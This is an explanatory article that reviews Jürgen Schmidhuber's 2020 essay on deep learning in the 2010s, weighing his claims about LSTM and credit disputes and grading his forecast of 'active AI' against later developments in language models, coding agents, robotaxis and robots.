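# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2020 review of deep learning in the 2010s and his forecast of "active AI" for the 2020s

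## The essay, its author and what it predicted

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. He has been scientific director of IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and since 2021 he has also directed the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. KAUST's profile page, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, also lists him as co-founder, president and chief scientist of NNAISENSE, a company that set out in 2014 to bring neural networks into heavy industry.

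On 20 February 2020 Schmidhuber posted "The 2010s: Our Decade of Deep Learning / Outlook on the 2020s" on his IDSIA homepage. Most of the essay is a history of the decade, told through the work of his own groups in Munich and Lugano. He has argued for years that the field credits other people with ideas his groups had first, and the history is part of that argument. He ends by forecasting that AI, after a decade of recognising patterns for internet companies, will start to run machines in the 2020s.

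### Some terms

A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output, and the network keeps nothing from one input to the next. A recurrent network carries an internal state from step to step, so its state after the tenth word of a sentence depends on that word and on its state after the ninth. Schmidhuber compares feedforward networks to pocket calculators and recurrent networks to general computers, and concludes that human-level AI would need something like a recurrent network.

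Recurrent networks are hard to train. The error signal has to travel back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, then after a hundred steps 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of the signal is left, and the network learns almost nothing from what happened a hundred steps ago. Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in 1991. LSTM deals with it by adding memory cells, whose content c changes at each step t by the rule

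c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

where g is candidate new content and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. With f near 1 and i near 0, the cell simply keeps what it holds, and the error signal passes back through it almost undiminished.

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no running state of this kind. It takes in a whole window of text and uses an operation called attention, which calculates how much weight each position should give to every other position available to it and combines their contents accordingly. A large language model is a large network, usually a Transformer, that learns first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. The first stage, pre-training, uses huge amounts of unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labelled examples either. The system acts, receives rewards,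 and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to them.

### What is in the essay

In the first of the essay's seven sections, Schmidhuber calls the 2010s the decade of LSTM and follows the network from handwriting contests in 2009 to Google's speech recognition, machine translation at Google and Facebook, and programs that beat professional video game players. The second section covers feedforward networks. His group showed in 2010 that deep ones could learn from labelled images without pre-training if they ran on fast graphics chips. In 2011 it built an image recogniser, DanNet, which won four competitions in a row before a similar network from Toronto won the better-known ImageNet contest in 2012. He also mentions a system that was built to spot defects in steel for the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and helped to get NNAISENSE started. It is the only example from heavy industry in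 his history of the decade, and it anticipates his forecast.

Section three compares the two families, feedforward networks for still images and LSTM for sequences such as speech and text. Schmidhuber gives Transformers one numbered item here, granting that they had begun to excel at language "despite their limited time windows" but adding that LSTM can quickly learn some language tasks that plain Transformers can't. In section four, he presents generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs and a second tries to tell them from real data, as a special case of artificial curiosity. This is his name for a 1990 principle of rewarding a learner for finding data from which its own model of the world can still learn. In section five, he briefly covers other popular topics of the decade, including learning to learn, world models and attention, and traces most of them to his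 own earlier papers. He ends that section by remarking that deep learning is "in most applications limited to passive pattern recognition". Section six is about privacy and the price of personal data, and section seven is the outlook.

Large language models appear nowhere in the seven sections. OpenAI's GPT-3, which made them famous among researchers, came out three months later.

### The forecasts

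The outlook starts from a contrast. Passive pattern recognition, meaning AI that classifies or predicts from the data it is given, had made Amazon, Alibaba, Google, Facebook and Tencent very rich, mostly through marketing. But marketing is a small part of the world economy. What Schmidhuber calls "Active AI" would go after the rest. He also calls it "Real World AI" or just "Real AI"; since about 2024 the usual name has been physical AI. These are the predictions in the wording of early 2020, with the one on data markets taken from section six:

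1. Active AI "will more and more invade the real world", where it will drive industrial processes, machines and robots.
2. The coming wave "will be much bigger than the previous AI wave", since it will reach every kind of production and not just marketing.
3. "Better self-driving cars" will be part of it, especially "fleets of simple electric cars with small & cheap batteries".
4. People will teach a robot to do something as intricate as assembling a smartphone "solely by visual demonstration, and by talking to it".
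5. It is "absurd" to think that big platform companies will dominate AI because they hold their users' data (babies, he points out, learn without it). AI "won't be controlled by a few big companies or governments".
6. The 2020s "will see attempts at creating efficient data markets", in which people sell their personal data, including parts of their medical records.
7. Since 1941, "every 5 years, compute has been getting 10 times cheaper", and this trend "won't break anytime soon".
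8. "Everybody will own cheap but powerful AIs".
9. An arms race "seems inevitable", yet almost all AI research in the decade will be about "making human lives longer & healthier & easier & happier".

(After that he moves on to self-replicating AIs that colonise the visible universe, but he puts those in "the more distant future".)

Only the seventh prediction includes a checkable number, a tenfold fall every five years in the price of a given amount of computation. At that rate, the price halves about every eighteen months and falls a hundredfold over a decade. Schmidhuber also applies the rule to the past. In Synced's *2020 in Review With Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2020), he says compute cost a million times as much in 1990 as in 2020, which matches six tenfold falls in thirty years. The eighth prediction depends on the seventh, because if computation keeps getting cheaper at that rate, households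 will soon be able to afford what only large companies can afford today.

### An older forecast

Schmidhuber had been making this prediction for more than a year before the essay. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview from December 2018, he already divides AI into the passive kind, which sells advertisements and accounts for "only one or two percent of the world economy", and machines that shape their data through their own actions. "A much bigger AI wave is coming", he tells Fridman. He also describes the smartphone robot that appears in the essay. A teacher holds up a slab of plastic and a screwdriver and says "not like that, like that" until the robot learns the job. The robot then finds faster ways of doing it by itself, and its owner stops the learning, makes a million copies and sells them. Schmidhuber says this was not yet possible. At the time he could show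 only a smaller result, in which NNAISENSE had used reinforcement learning to train model Audis to park without a teacher. The cars were much smaller than real ones and had cameras, laser scanners and a kind of pain sensor.

He told the robot story again, nearly word for word, in Emerj's *How Robots Learn*. Dan Faggella, the market-research firm's founder, interviewed him around the World Government Summit, which Emerj dates to February 2019. This interview has the clearest account of why industry should need active AI. Schmidhuber gives the example of a chemical plant where a few experts turn knobs and a handful of sensors give a very incomplete picture of what is going on inside. Nobody knows the best settings, so there are no correct answers to train a network on. A system that learns by trial and error could find settings that no human teacher could have supplied. Another conversation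 from 2019, which the podcaster Azeem Azhar later republished in *Azeem's Picks*, has the same theme. According to the programme notes, it covers why machines in the next wave will actively shape the data they perceive.

The essay uses "active" and "real" almost interchangeably, although they are different properties. In his interview with Emerj, Schmidhuber defines active AI as AI that interacts with an environment and whose actions change the data it receives next, which requires neither a factory nor a body. The StarCraft and Dota players he praises in the essay's first section were already active in this sense, but they acted in a virtual world. A 2026 AI agent that carries out a long task by using software tools and reacting to what they return is also active, without operating any machinery. Whether such agents support his forecast depends on which definition one takes. The essay's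 own wording (industrial processes, machines, robots, all of production) points to the physical one, as does the heading of its last section, which includes the phrase "Virtual AI v Real AI".

### Which text to grade

Schmidhuber openly revises his online essays. The companion piece on which this one builds, Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, shows its revision years next to his name. He has also revised the 2020 essay. Its earliest wording is in the copy that SwissCognitive, a Swiss AI network, reposted on 11 March 2020, twenty days after publication. That copy differs from the version he updated in 2025 in four ways that matter here.

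In the later version, Schmidhuber deleted his 2020 statement that "very few commercial NN applications are still based on unsupervised pre-training", presumably because large language models are made by pre-training on unlabelled text. He turned the flat prediction that AI won't be controlled by a few big companies into a statement of intent, and changed "will see" to "will likely see" in his forecast of attempts at data markets in the 2020s. He also added a claim that his group had already published a variant of the Transformer in 1991. The 2020 version lists that work, on networks that quickly reprogram the weights of other networks, but doesn't connect it to Transformers. He and two colleagues made that connection in print in 2021.

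Updating a homepage is not improper, but all four changes bring the text closer to what had happened by 2025, so the forecast should be judged on its 2020 wording. The softer line about big companies should not be read as a retreat, because Schmidhuber makes the prediction just as firmly in *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, a later, undated conversation quoted by a user on the forum of the search engine Mojeek. He says there that AI "will not be controlled by a few big AI utilities", because a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten.

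### Two ways of reading it

Even with the text settled, the forecast is hard to grade. Schmidhuber attached no probabilities, so it is unclear whether he was as certain of the robots as of the cheaper chips. He also didn't quantify "much bigger". Some of the predictions aren't tied to the decade. He expected the robot that learns by watching in "the not too distant future", about the same timing he had given in December 2018. The 2020s also have three years left.

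He also had a stake in the forecast. Right after predicting a much bigger wave, he writes, "That's why NNAISENSE is all about Real AI." Fifteen months earlier, the glassmaker Schott had led a financing round for the company and received a seat on its board, hoping to get more out of its glass production, according to Printed Electronics Now's *SCHOTT Invests in AI Start Up NNAISENSE* (2018). Schmidhuber cited this investment as his example when he told Emerj that old industry was waking up to active AI. His stake was scientific too, since he has worked since 1990 on the methods he expected to win, curiosity and learned models of the world. He presumably believed the forecast, having built a company on it, though NNAISENSE has since drifted towards asset management. His interests don't make him wrong, but they do make his confidence poor evidence of how likely the forecast was to come true.

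Schmidhuber's central prediction can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, he predicted that AI that learns would control more machines, vehicles and industrial processes over the 2020s than it had before. The words "more and more" support this reading. This was a fairly safe prediction, because learned control of machines was rare in 2020 and almost any progress would count as growth.

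On the strong reading, he predicted that physical AI would become a larger economic force than the platform AI of the 2010s. This is what "much bigger than the previous AI wave" means, and it could easily turn out false. The figure he gave Fridman, one or two percent of the world economy, can serve as a rough threshold. The world economy produced a little under $90 trillion in 2019, so the threshold would be about $0.9 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. This overstates the platforms' contribution, because it is closer to the size of marketing as a whole than to the part that AI brought in, but it gives the order of magnitude that physical AI would have to reach. Because the prediction compares physical AI with the wave before 2020, the success of large language models doesn't by itself refute the strong reading, and their revenue counts towards it only if they are running machines.

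## The claim that the 2010s were the decade of LSTM

Schmidhuber bases his expectations for the 2020s on his account of the 2010s, which combines three claims: that companies used LSTM very widely, that it was the decade's central technique, and that landmark systems built by others grew out of his groups' ideas. Company documents support the first claim. The second is arguable, given how much convolutional networks achieved, and the third is disputed.

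### How an LSTM cell remembers

Each step back in time through an LSTM cell multiplies the error signal by the gate f(t), which the network can learn to hold near 1. About 90 percent of the signal survives a hundred steps at f = 0.999, but almost none survives at f = 0.9. In a simple recurrent network, the corresponding factor depends on the weights, and nothing keeps it near 1.

The forget gate f sets how much old content the cell keeps, and the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is written to it. An output gate o controls how much of the content the rest of the network receives, through h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t)). The network computes all three gates at every step from the current input and its previous output h(t−1). Suppose a cell has to store the fact that the subject of a long sentence is plural. The input gate opens at the noun and then closes, the forget gate stays near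 1 through the words in between, and the output gate opens at the verb. Trained cells rarely behave this neatly. The 1997 version had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1, so the error flowed back undiminished but the cell could never clear its content. Schmidhuber dates the version with a forget gate, now the standard one, to 1999–2000.

Because every gate depends on h(t−1), a computer has to process a sequence in order, in both training and use. This became a serious limitation once companies wanted to train on much of the internet.

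### What companies did with it

Sak, Senior and colleagues announced in *Google voice search* (September 2015) that LSTM networks now handled voice searches in Google's app and dictation on Android phones. Google trained the networks with connectionist temporal classification, a 2006 method that also came from Schmidhuber's groups. It trains a network to output the right sounds in the right order without requiring a guess for every ten-millisecond slice of audio. The first models produced their output about 300 milliseconds late because they had learned to wait for more audio, and Google had to train them to respond sooner. The announcement reports better accuracy, especially in noise, but gives no error rates, so it can't confirm the essay's wording, "dramatically improved".

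Google's 2016 translation system is better documented. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a stack of eight LSTM layers that read the source sentence and another eight that wrote the translation. In side-by-side human ratings of simple, isolated sentences, the system made 60 percent fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced. Schmidhuber's essay describes the design as two connected LSTMs, but the system also had an attention mechanism linking the two halves, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues found that plain LSTM stacks worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so they could not have built this system with LSTM alone.

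The essay says Facebook made 30 billion LSTM translations a week in 2017. Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* gives 4.5 billion translations a day, or 31.5 billion a week, so the total is right. But some of them didn't use LSTM, because Facebook had already moved English-to-French and English-to-German to convolutional networks. These scored 12 and 14 percent higher than the previous systems on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

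The claim needs a similar qualification for game-playing systems. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, whose 4,096-unit LSTM held 84 percent of its roughly 159 million parameters. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game with 17 of the usual 117 characters. But in training, the error signal ran back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, according to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019). A signal that lost a tenth of its strength at every step would still keep about 19 percent after 16 steps. OpenAI Five's long-range learning came mostly from its reward scheme, in which a reward 14 minutes away still kept over a third of its weight. The LSTM cells could carry information forward for longer than two seconds, but the project didn't depend on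 learning across long gaps, the ability that made LSTM famous.

DeepMind's StarCraft player, AlphaStar, used a transformer to process the units on the map and fed the output to an LSTM that tracked the game over time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls these parts the "transformer torso" and the "deep LSTM core". Schmidhuber mentions the LSTM but not the transformer.

This doesn't refute the claim that LSTM was everywhere, but several of Schmidhuber's best examples were already hybrids that combined LSTM with attention, the central operation of the Transformer.

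### Was it the central technique?

The essay's best number comes from Google's data centres, where it says LSTM used more than a quarter of the computing power of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) by 2016, and convolutional networks used 5 percent. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, report 29 percent and 5 percent. Schmidhuber leaves out the largest share in their table, 61 percent for plain feedforward networks. The figures also cover only running trained networks on TPUs, since Google was still using ordinary graphics chips for training.

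A later paper on the same family of chips, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, continues the series:

| Network type | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward and recommendation | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | none listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

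The columns cover different chips. The 2016 and 2020 figures are for running networks, the 2022 figures are for training them, and the 2019 figures mix the two, so the fall from 29 to 2 percent probably overstates how fast the use of recurrent networks declined. Still, in the month Schmidhuber posted his essay, recurrent networks and Transformers were used about equally on Google's newest chip for running models.

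These shares measure one company's computing workload, which is a poor guide to what mattered most. Convolutional networks made up little of Google's workload in 2016, but their success in image recognition had started the industry's rush into deep learning, and DeepMind's Go player used them too. Schmidhuber partly concedes this by titling his second section "The Decade of Feedforward Neural Networks". Citations, his preferred measure, don't settle the question in LSTM's favour either. He compares the 1997 LSTM paper with other papers of the last millennium, and it comes out ahead. But in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) says that the most cited scientific article of the present century is the paper on ResNet, a convolutional network from Microsoft. He can count ResNet towards "our decade" only if it descends from LSTM, as he says it does in the essay.

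### ResNet and the Highway Network

In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Schmidhuber and two students introduced the Highway Network. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, in *Training Very Deep Networks*, took the gates of LSTM and used them between the layers of a feedforward network, and could then train networks hundreds of layers deep. A Highway layer turns its input x into

y = T(x) · H(x) + C(x) · x

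where H is the layer's ordinary computation, T is a gate for letting new material in and C is a gate for carrying the old material through. A ResNet layer computes y = F(x) + x. If both gates stay fixed at 1, the first formula becomes the second, and this is what Schmidhuber means when he calls ResNet a special case.

The algebra is right, though it proves less than he suggests. Highway Networks usually tie the gates together, with C = 1 − T, so the gates can't both equal 1. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber also point out in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) that putting F(x) = T(x) · [H(x) − x] into the ResNet formula gives the tied Highway formula. A tied Highway layer is therefore also a residual layer with a particular kind of F.

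He, Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet with Highway Networks in the paper that introduced it, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They called Highway Networks "concurrent" work and stressed that ResNet's shortcuts, unlike those in Highway Networks, have no parameters and never close. They added that Highway Networks had not shown better accuracy at depths beyond a hundred layers, while their own 152-layer network helped to win the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57 percent. They also doubted that vanishing gradients explained why deeper networks without shortcuts performed worse. Their 34-layer network without shortcuts had a higher error than the 18-layer version (28.5 against 27.9 percent), although its gradients looked healthy. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had the lower error of the two, at 25.0 percent.

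A few months later the same group compared plain shortcuts with Highway-style gates in a 110-layer network on a small-image benchmark. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) reported 6.61 percent error with plain shortcuts and 8.70 percent with the gates at their best setting. With badly chosen starting values, the gated network failed altogether. Their explanation is again the vanishing gradient. A gate below 1 on every shortcut shrinks the signal at each block, so a factor of 0.9 would leave about 0.3 percent of it after the network's 54 blocks.

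That explanation helps Schmidhuber, perhaps more than intended, because a shortcut fixed at 1 is the 1997 LSTM cell, which had no forget gate. He also replies that Highway Networks do about as well on ImageNet and better on language, citing a 2016 comparison in which his group called its experiments preliminary. "Concurrent" seems generous to Microsoft, since Highway Networks came seven months earlier. But publishing a more general formula first is different from finding the version that worked best, and removing the gates made a measurable difference. Highway Networks deserve credit as the nearest predecessor, though the mathematics can't establish that ResNet's inventors derived their design from them.

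### Adversarial networks and curiosity

The second dispute concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN pairs a generator with a detector. In Schmidhuber's 1990 version of artificial curiosity, one network produces outputs and another predicts how the environment will react to them, and each gains what the other loses. He argues that a GAN is the special case of this in which the environment's reaction is 1 if the output belongs to a given set of data and 0 if it doesn't.

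Goodfellow and colleagues had addressed a related claim in the 2014 paper, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, but it concerned a different idea of Schmidhuber's, predictability minimization (1991). In that method, a second network is trained to predict each hidden unit of the first from the others, and the first is trained to make those predictions fail. They named three differences from GANs. A GAN is trained entirely through the competition between its networks, whereas predictability minimization uses competition to keep hidden units independent while the network does another task. A GAN's generator gives the other network a rich output, such as an image, rather than a single number to compare. They also described GANs as a game between two players rather than one objective to minimise. The paper doesn't discuss the 1990 curiosity work, so it leaves Schmidhuber's main argument unanswered.

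His argument also has a gap. If the predictor were shown only generated images, the right answer would nearly always be 0, and it would soon learn to output 0 every time. It has to be shown real images too, and learning from that mixture makes a GAN's output realistic. The two designs also had different purposes. A curious system is designed to find experiences that its model can't yet predict, while a GAN is designed to imitate a fixed collection of data. Schmidhuber has a good claim to the general scheme of two networks in a zero-sum contest, where one learns to predict and the other learns to make those predictions fail. Using that scheme to produce realistic images was a further invention, and it made GANs popular.

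### GPT-3 and the return of pre-training

The disputes over credit have little bearing on the forecast. The essay's technical judgements matter more, and one was already out of date when Schmidhuber made it. He wrote that very few commercial applications still relied on unsupervised pre-training. But every Transformer in Google's February 2020 figures was a BERT model, a type Google introduced in 2018 that first learns to fill in missing words in unlabelled text. Pre-trained models therefore accounted for 28 percent of the work on the chip those figures covered. Schmidhuber was probably generalising from image networks, which used to be pre-trained layer by layer until his group helped make that unnecessary in 2010.

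His few lines on Transformers were also out of date. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Bapna, Foster et al., 2018) had already reported that convolutional networks overtook recurrent ones in translation and that Transformers then overtook both. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, June 2020) announced that Google had replaced its LSTM system. The new system used a Transformer to encode the source text and a recurrent network to generate the translation, because most of the gain came from the encoder and the recurrent decoder was much faster. The average improvement was 5 BLEU points, about as much as the LSTM system had brought four years earlier.

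The turning point was GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described on 28 May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It is a Transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as OpenAI Five had, and it could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens of text, only to predict the next token. Users could then describe a new task in plain language, add a few examples, and get reasonable answers without further training. GPT-3 translated, answered trivia questions and wrote short news articles that readers could hardly tell from human ones.

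LSTM had also learned next-word prediction, but on a smaller scale. A Transformer in training can work on every position of a text at once, since it already has the correct earlier words and needs no running state. Graphics chips are very good at such parallel work. Schmidhuber correctly saw the limited window as the Transformer's weakness, but he gave no weight to the faster training that came with it.

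### Does general AI need a recurrent network?

Schmidhuber's strongest technical claim is that feedforward networks are "fundamentally insufficient" for general AI. The success of Transformers, which he classifies as feedforward, seems to refute this, but a small problem called parity shows what he meant.

The task is to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network needs one bit of state, which it flips at every 1 and leaves unchanged at every 0. On the string 1011 the state goes 1, 1, 0, 1, so the answer is odd. The same rule works for a string of a million digits.

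A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it performs the same number of consecutive steps however long the string is. Attention adds to the difficulty because it averages. Changing one digit in a thousand reverses the parity but may shift an average by only a thousandth. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Michael Hahn (2020) proved that under standard assumptions the influence of any single digit fades as the string grows, so the network becomes less able to give a confident answer. A Transformer can still solve parity. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) set the weights by hand so that it does so at every length, but ordinary training doesn't readily find such weights. GPT-3 showed a similar weakness in arithmetic. Given a few examples, and without writing out intermediate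 steps, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time and five-digit numbers only 9 percent of the time.

The difficulty goes away if the Transformer can write out its working. For 1011 it writes the running parity, 1, 1, 0, 1. It needs only the last digit it wrote and the next one in the string to produce each digit, so the written digits serve as the recurrent state. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems this lets a Transformer solve. A Transformer that answers at once can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input length, it can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including parity. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial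 of the input length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

This supports part of Schmidhuber's claim. A language model that reads its own output before writing the next word forms a loop, and general computation does need a loop of some kind. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes heavy use of that loop. But the essay places the recurrence in the network itself and treats the Transformer as the more limited machine, when a feedforward network inside a loop of text was enough and was much easier to train on a large scale. His theoretical point about computation holds up fairly well, although it was wrong as advice on what to build in 2020.

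Recurrent networks have since made a partial comeback because they need less memory for long texts. A Transformer stores data on every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size. In 2024 Hochreiter's group published xLSTM, which has two new kinds of cell. One keeps the old step-by-step recurrence and can solve parity. The other stores a matrix instead of a single number and doesn't depend on the previous output, so training can run in parallel. In 2025 the group scaled up to a 7-billion-parameter language model that used only the parallel kind.

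Linear attention makes the same trade-off by replacing the growing store with one matrix, to which each new token adds an entry. In 2021 Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as his fast-weight networks of 1991, and they added a rule for correcting old entries instead of only adding new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses a descendant of that rule in three of every four layers and ordinary attention in the fourth, and Alibaba kept this mixture for Qwen3.5 in February 2026. But the Chinese company MiniMax, which had used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of a model in January 2025, returned to full attention that October.

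So some current language models use ideas from Schmidhuber's own line of research. But these layers usually multiply their stored content by factors between 0 and 1, and computing parity requires a factor of −1 to flip the state. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that allowing negative factors restores the ability to compute parity. Companies adopted hybrids that lacked this ability because they wanted to make long texts cheaper to process.

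## Active AI in machines, robots and industry

Schmidhuber's outlook describes the 2010s as passive and virtual and the 2020s as active and real, which treats two separate changes as one. The AI players of StarCraft and Dota were already active, though only in virtual worlds. His own example from heavy industry, the network that spotted defects in ArcelorMittal's steel, was physical but passive, since it only labelled pictures of the metal.

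### A recommender, a taxi and a coding agent

A shopping recommender estimates how likely a customer is to click on each product and shows the most likely ones. Schmidhuber associates this kind of passive, virtual AI with the 2010s, though the distinction between passive and active isn't sharp even here. A shop only has click data for products it has displayed, so its recommendations affect the data it later trains on. Google engineers were already using reinforcement learning to choose YouTube videos in 2018, which makes that recommender active by the definition Schmidhuber gave Emerj.

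A driverless taxi uses active AI in the physical world. If it edges into a junction, other drivers brake or swerve, so its cameras record a different scene than if it had waited.

A coding agent is active because each action changes what it reads next, and virtual because nothing moves outside the computer. When a user asks it to fix a bug, for example, the language model writes a command to open a file. An ordinary program runs the command, and the result goes into the model's text window. The model then edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again.

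Agents of this kind are the big development that Schmidhuber missed. They improved quickly on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source software. The best model fixed about 2 percent of the bugs when the test came out in October 2023. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fixed about 81 percent of a subset that human programmers had checked for fairness. Agents have also started to reach factories through software. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the third-quarter results of the Chinese internet company Baidu, Baidu's Famou agent has industrial customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial sectors. Famou searches for better algorithms for tasks such as scheduling, and customers use them to run their operations. This affects production, though it is still some way from a network driving a machine.

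Schmidhuber was right that AI would begin to act, but it did so on a large scale in software first. He had noted the likely reason when he called the real world "much more complex than virtual worlds, and less forgiving". A coding agent can fail a test a thousand times in an afternoon at almost no cost, while a robot learning to handle phones breaks them when it drops them. The internet also offered plenty of code to learn from, but nobody had built a comparable collection of recorded hand movements.

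### Driverless taxis

Schmidhuber's forecast for physical machines has done best on the roads. By its own account, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in early 2020, of which 5 to 10 percent, or at most 200, had nobody at the wheel. By October 2026 it was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 American cities, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Its fleet had reached about 4,000 cars, and the company reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026.

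Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses California regulators' data to count 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, about 50 percent more than a year earlier. But in the third quarter the cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider. Waymo's remote staff had to help a stopped car about four times per hundred rides. Collisions, including even the lightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable figures.

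Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, though in some, such as London, it was only testing. 杨 reports that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. Waymo's cars drove 54 million in California alone. China had suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after about a hundred cars went out of control in Wuhan, whereas a hundred bad recommendations on a shopping website could go unnoticed. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that the authorisation was back in force.

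Schmidhuber's more specific prediction, of "simple electric cars with small & cheap batteries", has mostly not come true. Waymo built its service on the Jaguar I-Pace, a luxury electric car with a 90 kWh battery, and added 29 cameras as well as radar and laser scanners. Tesla's Cybercab is much closer to his prediction. InsideEVs' *Full Tesla Cybercab Specs* lists a 48 kWh battery and a weight of 3,113 pounds (1.4 tonnes), which made it the lightest electric car on the American market. It went into service only in September 2026, when Tesla had driven about one million miles without supervision, some 200 million fewer than Waymo, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

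His reasoning may still prove sound. The average Waymo ride in California is 4.25 miles, and InsideEVs estimates the Cybercab's range at 293 miles. Even if it drove nearly half its miles empty, as Waymo's cars do, it could complete about 35 rides on one charge. A city taxi therefore doesn't need a big battery, but Waymo is ahead so far with more expensive cars.

### Factories

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, compared with fewer than 400,000 in 2019. This increase doesn't establish that the forecast was right, because the count includes any reprogrammable arm, however it is controlled. Most such arms repeat a fixed program. A technician moves the arm to a series of points, the controller stores them, and the robot retraces the path. If the part lies two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it unless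 someone has added a sensor to correct for the shift. Installations passed 500,000 in 2021 and then stayed roughly flat through 2024, which doesn't suggest an AI boom either. Learned control could still be spreading inside robots that factories would have bought anyway, but this wouldn't change the Federation's totals.

Humanoid robots are newer, much rarer and more dependent on learning. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, most of them Chinese. Many went to laboratories, shows and data collection centres, so the number doing practical work is smaller than the number shipped. In one of the better documented factory jobs, robots from the American company Figure loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running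 time, equivalent to about seven months of forty-hour weeks.

One industrial example closely matches the chemical plant that Schmidhuber described to Emerj. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a reinforcement learning system run a distillation column for 35 days. It had to keep the product pure while making good use of waste heat. Conventional controllers couldn't manage this, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The system had learned on a simulator, so it made its worst mistakes there. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control. This fits Schmidhuber's prediction well, but it is one column in one plant, and a system trained on a simulator of that column can't simply be moved to another.

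### See-and-do robotics

The smartphone robot is the most concrete prediction in the essay. Its strictest condition is that people should teach the robot only by showing and talking, "without touching or otherwise directly guiding the robot". Schmidhuber compared this to teaching a child.

Robots now come closest to it with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movement. An early one was RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It starts as a model trained on images and text from the web. An encoder cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction, say "pick up the apple", become lists of numbers too, and a Transformer relates all of them to one another. Then it predicts the next token, exactly as a language model does, except that the tokens now stand for movements. RT-2 divides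 the range of each movement into 256 equal steps, so that a whole number k from 0 to 255 stands for

a = a_min + (k/255) · (a_max − a_min)

If the hand can move between 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres right in one step, 191 means about 5 centimetres to the right. Seven such numbers set the hand's change of position, its rotation and its grip, and an eighth signals whether the task is finished. Ordinary control software turns these numbers into motor currents, the hand moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

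Writing out movements one number at a time is slow. The American start-up Physical Intelligence found a faster way in its model π0 (2024), which produces fifty successive commands for the joints at once. It starts with random numbers A and repeats the step

A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

ten times. Here o stands for the images, the instruction and the present joint angles, and v is a correction that the network has learned from recorded movements. After ten corrections, the noise has become a smooth motion lasting about a second. The robot carries out part of it and looks again.

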